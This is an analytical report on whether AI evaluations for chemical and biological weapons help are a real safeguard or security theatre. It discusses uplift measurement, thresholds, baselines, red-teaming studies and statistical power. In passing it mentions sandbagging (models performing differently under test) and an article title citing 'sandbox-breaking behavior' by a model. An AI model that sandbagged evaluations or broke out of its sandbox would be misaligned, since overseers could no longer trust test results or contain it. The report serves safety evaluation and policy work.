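# Are tests of whether AI models help people make chemical and biological weapons security theatre or a real safeguard?

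## What the tests are and how companies use them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology and chemistry. A model that can help a student plan an experiment may also be able to help someone plan an attack. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable models have tested how much those models would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and government bodies and research groups now run such tests too. The field is usually called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but this report covers only the first two. If a company finds that its model would help too much, or can no longer show that it wouldn't, the company is supposed to add protections, such as filters on what the model will answer and tighter security around the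 files that make up the model.

Critics who call the tests security theatre argue either that the tests assume an attacker cannot find public information, or that they measure knowledge when the real barriers are skill and materials. Defenders reply that without the tests, nobody would know when a model had become dangerous enough to need protections.

### Uplift

Most of these tests are meant to measure uplift, directly or indirectly. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. It can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. If 20% of a group with ordinary internet access complete a laboratory exercise, and 40% of a similar group complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or 2x.

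A model that doubles the success rate may add many successes or hardly any. Suppose 20% of people complete an exercise without a model and 40% complete it with one. The ratio is 2x and the difference is 20 percentage points. Making a weapon takes many steps, but suppose for simplicity that there are two, that the exercise stands for one of them, and that only 5% of people manage the other, with or without a model. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, 1% of people complete both without the model and 2% complete both with it. The ratio is still 2x, but the difference is now one percentage point. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined.

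Ratios also have a maximum whenever scores do. If the comparison group scores 25%, a perfect score is only 4x. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a possible case of this in the safety document for Claude Opus 4, a model from the developer Anthropic. For one trial, Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at 5x the internet baseline of 25%, or 125%. This could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the document didn't give the range of possible scores.

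Test results depend on the baseline, meaning what the comparison group may use. The trials in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's thresholds, uses the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use, as its baseline. A new model might give a novice far more help than the 2021 tools did, but almost no more than a rival model that anyone can already download. Its uplift over the 2021 baseline would then be large, while its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, would be close to zero.

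### Four kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological safety tests by method into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies. Controlled studies can take place on paper or in a laboratory, and the two produce different enough evidence that it makes sense to count them separately, giving four kinds of test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to the model alone and score, usually by machine. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models and over time. A frequent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which the model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. When Ho and Berg counted in June 2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

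In red-teaming, experts question the model as an attacker might, follow up on its answers and judge how dangerous they are. They can test a model without protections to learn what information it can provide, or the finished product to learn whether its protections work. Red-teaming normally has no comparison group, so experts can estimate uplift only from their own opinion of what an attacker could have found elsewhere.

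A planning trial compares how well people plan an attack with and without a model's help. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Nobody built anything, and Anthropic describes such trials as "imperfect proxies" for real attacks, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words).

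Wet-lab trials make the same comparison in a laboratory, where participants handle physical materials and carry out ordinary procedures that stand in for dangerous ones. Only this kind of test can detect the tacit knowledge people learn with their hands, which the literature calls "somatic". These trials are slow and expensive. Ho and Berg doubted that a developer could afford one for every release and suggested running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months.

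All four kinds of test depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A capable model can look harmless if it refuses every question or is prompted badly, so developers often test a version without safeguards. A model might also perform differently under test than in real use, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging". OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

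### From a threat model to a protection

A test result means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker, what they want to do and what they lack. Anthropic's threat model starts from a person who can search the internet but finds it full of contradictory and misleading material, and who has nobody to ask when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A good enough model could help with both problems. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* covers both people with minimal expertise who want to recreate a known threat and highly skilled people who want help with a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges there that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though one that is "not absolute".

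OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it meets certain criteria. The model must have a plausible path to causing severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be new, meaning the same attacker could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons meet these criteria, while OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower category for further research.

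The next step is to choose a test of whatever the attacker lacks. If a novice has no one to ask when a procedure fails, a troubleshooting benchmark is relevant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists one such benchmark, the VCT, among the tests for the company's lower weapons threshold. If the novice can't put together a workable plan, a planning trial is more relevant. The Frontier Model Forum divides the route to a biological weapon into stages, from the first idea through to release, and a single test may cover only one of them.

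A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, stricter safeguards follow. A rule-out test can show that a danger is absent, for instance because the model fails at things any useful assistant would have to manage, while a rule-in test can show that the danger is present. A company might apply the stricter safeguards only once the danger is ruled in, or as soon as it can no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on the second, more cautious rule. OpenAI did so for *ChatGPT agent*, while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

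The last step is to protect the model against misuse by customers and against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run it without any filter. The most visible protection against misuse is a classifier, a program that monitors what goes into and comes out of the model and blocks certain material. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available form, Claude Fable 5.2, has classifiers that block most biology research tasks, and a different model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations can apply for the less restricted form, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme for the life sciences.

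### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its testing. The current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026.

CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this level if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to deploy them. For models at this level, Anthropic commits to maintaining a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers, continual testing for ways around them, exemptions for trusted users, and controls against theft.

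CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing them. The attacker Anthropic describes is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that could use the model to go all the way from design to deployment. With access only to the best AI models of 2023, that team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"). For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, and says it will work out the most worrying pathways and share them with policymakers.

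OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is its "High" level in biology and chemistry. A model is High if it can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model outside the company, and High also requires security controls. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says that at Critical it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

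The framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version. In September, OpenAI (2026) still used the existing framework's levels in the safety document for its model GPT-6 Astra.

The CB-1 and High thresholds serve the same purpose in most cases, but the attacker in CB-1 has to deploy the weapon as well as make it, while High requires only making it. High also includes an explicit baseline, which the wording of CB-1 lacks, so Anthropic adds the comparison with the internet only when it designs a test.

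Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", such as how many novices would have to succeed or how much more often than before. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have changed that judgement. The complaint seems fair. With thresholds in this form, a company has to use its judgement to decide how much weight to give the test results as evidence.

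### Who runs the tests

AI developers run most of these tests themselves. They have the earliest access to the models and can remove the safeguards. But a bad result means extra friction for their own product, which Ho and Berg point out gives them a reason to test or report too little. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

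Two government bodies do similar work: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Anthropic says it has voluntarily given both access to models before release. It argues that governments know things about real attackers' plans and intentions that a company does not. The two bodies also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, using benchmarks and red-teaming.

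The main organisations working on these tests outside government are RAND, an American policy research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. RAND ran a planning study with human participants and has since analysed more than 30 language models. SecureBio created the VCT, which developers now use in their own testing.

Outside testers have less reason than developers to make a model look safe, but Ho and Berg found in 2025 that these testers ran tests less often than developers did, might not get the newest models before release, and sometimes did not disclose which models they had tested. Of the eight developers in the same review, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing that Ho and Berg could find about whether they tested for biological risk.

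## What it would mean for a test to be security theatre

A company that publishes its weapons tests gives people a reason to feel safer, whether or not they are. Popik's *Security Theater* traces the phrase to *Beyond Fear*, a 2003 book by the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier. Schneier wrote in the book that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives as examples the photo ID checks in office buildings and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after 9/11 with no bullets in their guns. He complains that nobody has explained how checking that a visitor has a photo ID makes a building safer.

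Schneier's 2009 essay defines security theatre by its effects, as a measure that makes people feel more secure without making them more secure. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". The definition by effects suits AI tests better, because outsiders can rarely establish what a company wanted from a test, and a test can be useless even when the team running it is sincere.

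Schneier thinks security theatre is sometimes justified. Some hospitals put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent abduction, although the chance of an abduction in the United States is about 1 in 375,000. He thinks the tags mainly calm parents whose fear is greater than the risk, and he approves. Tests of whether AI models help people make weapons would be hard to defend in the same way. Comforting parents with tags is harmless only because the risk of abduction is known to be tiny, and people disagree about how large the risk from AI models is.

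### A capability test blocks nobody

An ID check is meant to stop an attacker from reaching a target, so we can ask whether it does. A capability test doesn't block anyone. Attackers never encounter it, and it doesn't change what the model can do. If we applied Schneier's definition literally, every capability test would be theatre, and so would every blood test, because blood tests don't cure disease.

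Medicine has a better standard for tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. Doctors have a treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which the case for treating balances the case against. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, points out that a very accurate test may add little if the patient's probability of disease is below that threshold and would stay below it whatever the result. A less accurate test can be more useful if its result would move that probability across the threshold.

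The same standard applies to AI tests. A capability test can protect people only by changing a later decision, so it is theatre if it reassures people without improving any decision that protects them.

### Four charges

People who call the tests theatre may be making any of four complaints:

- The test measures the wrong thing.
- No result would change what the company does.
- Outsiders cannot check the result.
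- The protection that the test triggers does not reach a real attacker.

Each needs different evidence, and a good answer to one leaves the others standing.

To show that a test measures the wrong thing, a critic would need to find that higher scores don't mean more real help. For example, scores might rise steeply from one model to the next while novices who use the models get no better at realistic tasks. A defender would need to show that scores predict how well those novices do. The charge of security theatre can also be partly right, because a test may be able to rule out danger without being able to confirm it. Ho and Berg argue that a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous".

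A test can also measure the wrong thing if it assumes the wrong kind of attacker. Schneier calls an overly specific attack scenario a "movie-plot threat", and objects that a defence against one works only if the defenders happen to guess the plot. A company that tests for a single imagined attacker has the same problem. Evidence about how real attackers have worked would help show whether the company guessed well.

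The charge that no result would change anything is a criticism of the company rather than the test. The best rebuttal would be a document, written before the test, that states what the company would do in response to each result, along with a record of the company following it even when that was expensive. A long run of reassuring results followed by releases doesn't rebut the charge, because a company that ignored its tests would have released the models too. Protections added after a worrying result aren't conclusive evidence either if the company had already decided to add them.

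Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the safety reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the developers stated concretely in its report what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results. Reed and his co-authors accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole. They ask only that it publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk, which it could revise later.

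Whether outsiders can check a result depends on what the company publishes and whom it gives access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its criteria include reporting a sample question, the safeguards active during the test and a description of any human comparison group. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the three reports and found that eight of its 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none.

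Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier format with one correct answer to pick per question. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but a reader would have needed to know that this format might hide an improvement.

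Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details of a test secret, since those details might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Such a statement, or a successful repeat of the test by outsiders, would largely answer the charge of theatre. A test that outsiders can't check can still be a real safeguard if the company acts on the result to protect people. Good documentation, meanwhile, doesn't show that a test is useful, and the STREAM standard covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test.

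*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes a change in how four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) argue that their models are safe. They used to say that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. They then began to say that their most powerful models might have them, but that classifiers and security measures stop extremists from exploiting them. On this argument, the capability test shows only that safeguards are needed, and public safety depends on whether those safeguards work.

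A critic could prove the charge of security theatre by showing that people with an attacker's resources can get dangerous help past the classifiers or steal the model. It would also be enough to show that they can get the same help from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Schneier makes the equivalent point about terrorism when he argues that money spent defending railways is wasted if the terrorists bomb a shopping mall instead. To refute the charge, a company would need to show that determined attempts to break its safeguards had failed, and give some reason to think that attackers have no equally good model to turn to.

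### Listing the results

One way to check whether a test could change anything is to list its possible results before running it, along with the action each would lead to. If every result leads to the same action, the test has no protective value.

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, which have built equally capable models and are about to run an identical troubleshooting benchmark on them.

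| Result | What Alder would do | What Birch would do |
|---|---|---|
| The model does worse than novices with internet access | Release it with ordinary filters | Release it with ordinary filters |
| The model does better than novices but worse than experts | Delay release and run a laboratory trial | Release it with ordinary filters and call the result inconclusive |
| The model does better than experts | Add classifiers and tighter security before release | Release it with ordinary filters and point out that written questions can't measure laboratory skill |

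If both models do worse than novices, the companies will behave identically and can publish identical reports. Nobody reading those reports could tell that Alder's test was a safeguard and Birch's was theatre, because the difference is in what the companies would have done with other results. Birch's remark about laboratory skill may well be true, but Birch knew it before the test. If it is a good enough reason to set aside the highest possible score, the test could not have protected anyone.

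Birch needn't be acting in bad faith. Suppose, to simplify, that the benchmark has only two results, high and low, and that 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones score high. Suppose also that each company initially thinks its model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and 45 of those would score high. Of the 950 harmless models, 285 would score high. So a model that scores high has a 14% chance of being dangerous (45 out of 330), and one that scores low has a less than 1% chance (5 out of 670).

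Suppose Alder adds protections whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, while Birch honestly believes they are worthwhile only above 50%. The test result then determines whether Alder adds protections, but Birch would not add them after either result. For a result to change its decision, Birch would have to find a more discriminating test or lower its threshold.

A test can also be redundant because the company is already cautious. If Alder had started from a 60% chance of danger instead of 5%, a high score would have raised it to 82% and a low score would have reduced it to 18%. Alder would have added protections either way, so the public would have been just as safe without the test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same pattern in medicine, where doctors do nothing when a disease is unlikely enough, treat without further testing when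 it is likely enough, and test in between. A company that applies safeguards because it can't rule danger out may be like a doctor who treats without waiting for a decisive test.

The list can't show that a test measures the right thing, since a company that tossed a coin and added protections on heads would also have two results and two actions. It also can't show that the protections work. Running a harder test counts as a different action only if some result eventually leads to protection. If every high score leads only to a harder test, the whole series is theatre.

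Others besides the company may also act on a result. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published results help others forecast dangerous abilities and prepare for them. If Birch published a high score, a government might step in even if Birch did nothing. The list should therefore include anyone who will see the result. Their possible response is one reason publication matters for safety as well as trust.

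### False alarms

Security theatre gives people false comfort, but a test can also alarm them needlessly. In the example that starts from 5%, 285 of the 330 high scores come from harmless models, so anyone who took a high score as proof of danger would be wrong about six times in seven. Alder's rule could still be sensible, since missing a danger might be far worse than adding an unnecessary protection.

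False alarms do harm too. Classifiers that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate researchers, and money spent on an exaggerated threat can't be spent on a real one.

Some criticism of weapons tests is about false alarms. If a test assumes that an attacker can't find public information, it will make the model look more dangerous than it is. That may be a serious flaw, but it doesn't make the test theatre unless the test also gives people false comfort about something else.

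### Red-teaming in 2024 and since

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, applied the phrase "security theater" to red-teaming. They examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers, covering harms of all kinds. One exercise dealt specifically with national security, but over half the papers concerned harms with disputed definitions, such as hate speech.

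They found no agreement across six exercises on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what counted as success. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to produce whatever harmful output was easiest, while two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found for only three of the six exercises, and did not publish the full cost of any.

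All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This doesn't show that the exercises were theatre, because developers did propose or make other changes, and those count as different actions. But the public descriptions of the changes were often too vague for Feffer and his co-authors to tell whether the problems had been dealt with. They warned that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping", where a company offers assurance by saying it did some red-teaming but gives no further details. They concluded that red-teaming was valuable, but that it came close to theatre when people presented it as the answer to every possible risk. They acknowledged that they could see only what the companies had disclosed.

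Reporting has improved since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now commonly publish the results of tests they run before release, and both the EU AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, require some sharing of information about risks. Red-teaming still varies widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some didn't define harm, while others gave a detailed list of categories. Some researchers published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

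These differences can affect the results. In the same work, AI agents made 22,500 attacks on five models under varying instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. A company could therefore unintentionally make a model look safer by briefing its testers differently. The attackers were AI agents, so the experiment didn't measure how much the briefing would affect human weapons experts. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift trials, so a company can follow it fully without publishing anything about how it briefed its experts.

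## The argument that the information is already available

Language models learn their biology from text that people have already written, and much of that text is free to read. So one of the earliest objections to weapons tests was that a model can't give an attacker anything that a search engine couldn't. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes this idea as the basis of early scepticism about the danger. The argument has four steps:

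1. The knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is public.
2. Anyone able to act on that knowledge is also able to find it.
3. So a model that repeats the knowledge adds nothing to what an attacker could do.
4. So a test showing that a model has the knowledge doesn't show any risk.

Much of the relevant science is public. Some know-how passes only from person to person, but a model can't have read what nobody wrote down, so this gap in the public record isn't by itself a reason to test models. However, a model can combine published findings into an answer that nobody has published, such as a likely reason why a particular experiment failed.

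It is harder to accept that anyone able to act on the knowledge can also find it. Taken literally, that claim implies that a tutor can't help a student who has access to a library. The sceptic needs a more careful version, which is that most people who could do the practical work can also find and understand the literature.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and that 50 of them could do the practical work if they had the right information. If all 50 can already find it, a model that only supplies information adds no capable attackers, however much it teaches the other 950. If only 20 of the 50 can find it, the model could raise the number of capable attackers from 20 to 50. The average person may be equally bad at searching the literature in both cases, so we couldn't tell which case we are in by testing average people. The sceptic has some reason to expect the first case,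 since laboratory training usually includes learning to read papers. But a person can have the practical skills without being able to find the information, such as a technician who is good at lab work but has never had to design an experiment.

### A demand for evidence

The best scholarly version of the argument comes from Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), who asked in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* whether anyone had shown that models give people better access to dangerous information than they easily have already. This version doesn't rely on everyone being good at searching. The group included academics and staff of Cohere and Mistral, two companies that build language models.

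Their question is about marginal risk, and they cite earlier work by two of their co-authors for the idea. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out what anyone who claims that a model is dangerous should have to establish. That person should first identify the threat, how serious it is without the model, and what defences already exist. Only then can they present evidence that the model adds to the threat. They should also consider how easily society could defend against the added threat, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

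By this standard, Peppin and colleagues judged the evidence for alarm to be thin. They concluded that the language models then available did not "meaningfully increase" the risk that someone could plan and conduct a biological attack, compared with having internet access. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government body, had reached much the same view in January 2024.

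This is a weaker claim than "a model adds nothing", and easier to defend. It applies only to particular models at a particular time, so it may not hold for newer ones. It is also no reason to stop testing. Peppin and his co-authors asked for better experiments with clear controls. A trial with an internet-only group would fit that request and could show whether the availability of the information makes a model harmless. Their criticism applies most strongly to tests with no comparison group, where a high score may show only that the model was trained on papers anyone can read.

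People still disagree about who has the burden of proof, and the amount of information on the internet can't settle that. Peppin and his co-authors think that the attention and money going to biological risk need scientific support. A defender of testing can answer that when the possible harm is a pandemic, a lack of evidence that a model helps people make weapons isn't a good reason to assume that it doesn't.

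### Four attackers

Whether public information is as good as free depends on who is looking for it.

The information isn't already available to a novice, who doesn't know which terms to search for or which sources to trust. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and probably failing to find the pieces oneself. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos that a chatbot, unlike a web search, will answer any number of follow-up questions and help its user fix problems. Experiments support them on the narrow point of finding answers. In one, by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with models answered biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet.

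The sceptic can accept all of this and still say that a novice who can't search the literature can't do the laboratory work either. But that is an argument about skill rather than the availability of information, and it holds only as long as models can't teach the skill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about such novices because he thinks there may be many people with a motive for mass killing and very few who also have the expertise.

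Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern an attacker with some training. Such a person can read a paper and follow a procedure, but their training covers a narrow field. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the free public database of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reporter found the entry but could make little sense of it. Claude could explain the terms, though the reporter thought that using the result would still be exhausting. The information was available in the sceptic's sense, but an educated person in a neighbouring field couldn't use it unaided.

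An expert team can easily find the literature in its own field and tell good work from bad, but an attack calls for several kinds of expertise, which the team may lack or find hard to combine. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and killed people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. David Manheim, the founder of a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult never worked out how to use the agent to full effect. Götting thinks that researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side, which is what most evaluations test.

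A state programme can hire the specialists it lacks; the Soviet programme Biopreparat, for example, employed thousands of researchers. A government with that kind of staff, plus libraries and secure laboratories, can get public information easily, so the sceptic's claim that the information is already available is close to true. But a model can also supply labour. It can draft documents, analyse data and criticise a plan faster than an employee can. To measure what a model adds to a state programme, testers would have to compare scientists who have a model with equally good scientists who have colleagues and a budget. Tests that use novices with a search engine as the comparison group don't measure this.

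Test results for one kind of attacker can mislead about another. A model that explains basic terms well might greatly expand what a novice can do but be useless to an expert, while another might save experts months but do little for novices, who don't know what to ask it. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It adds that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

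### The first studies

Researchers began to test the availability argument in 2023. For *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues asked three groups of three or four students without scientific training to use chatbots, including GPT-4, to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. They concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic accessible to many more people, including some with almost no laboratory experience.

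The exercise couldn't support that conclusion because, as Peppin and colleagues point out, no group tried the same task with only the internet. The students may have learned a great deal from the chatbots, but they might have learned as much from a search engine. The study showed that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners, but it didn't measure uplift.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND added the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They recruited 45 participants with varying experience of biology and of language models, and randomly assigned small groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Each group planned an attack on paper, and experts scored the plans. Groups with a model did not score significantly higher than groups without one. The study used two models. Groups with one scored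 slightly lower than the internet-only groups, and groups with the other scored slightly higher.

RAND's participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. A refusal withholds information and also uses up time that the person could have spent searching. The results therefore reflect both the models' capabilities and their refusals. They are a fair guide to how much those products could have helped an unskilled attacker at the time, but a poor guide to how much the same models could have helped someone who had got past the safeguards. This means the study can't show whether the safeguards were needed.

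OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4, which it published in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with GPT-4. To reduce refusals, OpenAI used a research version of the model with weaker guardrails. Graders scored the answers out of 10. Among the PhD holders, access to the model raised the average score by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. Among the students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41.

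OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, and this became the most disputed part of the study. The trial measured many outcomes, which raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the model affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of outcomes, so the threshold for each of the ten would be 0.5%. OpenAI made a correction of this kind, but acknowledged that the experts' gain in overall accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, objected that the correction had hidden a worrying result.

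Researchers normally make this correction when they most want to avoid a false discovery. In a safety test, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and the trial was small enough to miss one easily. Suppose that 25 experts had the model and 25 did not, and that their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, meaning that most people scored within about 1.5 points of the average. By a standard calculation, the trial would have a four in five chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points. With a correction for ten outcomes, the gain would have to be about 1.5 points to have the same chance of being detected, and the trial would usually miss a real gain of 0.88 points.

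A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" does not show that there was no uplift. The results from RAND and OpenAI make it unlikely that the models of 2023 helped people enormously with planning, but they are compatible with modest help or none. In OpenAI's study, experts also gained more than students. If models only saved people the trouble of looking things up, we might expect the people who are worst at it to gain the most. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that experts ask better questions.

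Peppin and his co-authors list these trials in a table with one more, in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving its full methods. They write in the caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but their entry for Claude 3 lists its statistical significance as unclear. They also note that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies that had an internet comparison. Their conclusion therefore rested on two small trials and a company's summary. That evidence is enough to reject the confident alarm of 2023, but not to show that models are harmless because the information is already available.

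All these studies tested models that are now several generations old, and experts still disagree about the current ones. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks models such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on today's biological risk, according to Enikos. David Relman, a microbiologist also at Stanford, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that there is no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk.

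### The choice of baseline

Comparing novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet addresses the objection that everything is already online. Other comparisons are possible, and the choice can decide the result. If 52% of novices complete a planning task with a new model, for example, whether the model appears to help depends on how many complete it in the comparison group.

| What the comparison group uses | Comparison group's success | Uplift from the new model |
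|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 20% | 32 percentage points |
| The same developer's model from last year | 44% | 8 percentage points |
| A rival's open-weight model | 50% | 2 percentage points |

The new model is the same in every row. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed what novices can do should look at the comparison with the internet. The comparison with the developer's own older model helps track the pace of progress and check whether last year's safety case still applies. The comparison with the rival's open-weight model shows what this release would add for an attacker who can already download that one. A company could honestly report any of the three figures, but a reader who saw only the last might conclude that AI makes little difference.

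The internet baseline is also getting harder to set up. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so an "internet-only" group will be using a language model unless the researchers block these answers. People used to chatbots may also have become worse at searching without them, which would make a new model look more helpful than it would have to the same people in 2021.

A more serious problem with measuring against the latest rival is that small increases can add up without any model reaching the limit. Suppose that two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model raises novices' success rate on the task by 4 percentage points over the best model already available. Both companies have promised to add strong protections if a model adds 10 points or more. Success starts at 20% with the internet alone and reaches 60% after ten releases, but neither company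 has had to add the protections because each model added only 4 points. If they had measured against the internet alone, they would have reached the limit at the third release, when success stood at 32%.

Defenders of the rival baseline point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a rival's model already gets novices to 56%, a company that holds back its own model keeps success at 56% instead of 60%, and legitimate users lose any benefit the model would have brought. This is the right comparison for a single release, provided that attackers can get the rival's model and use it as effectively, without facing safeguards that the new model lacks. But it leaves out the release's effect on later decisions, since the new model becomes the baseline for the next one.

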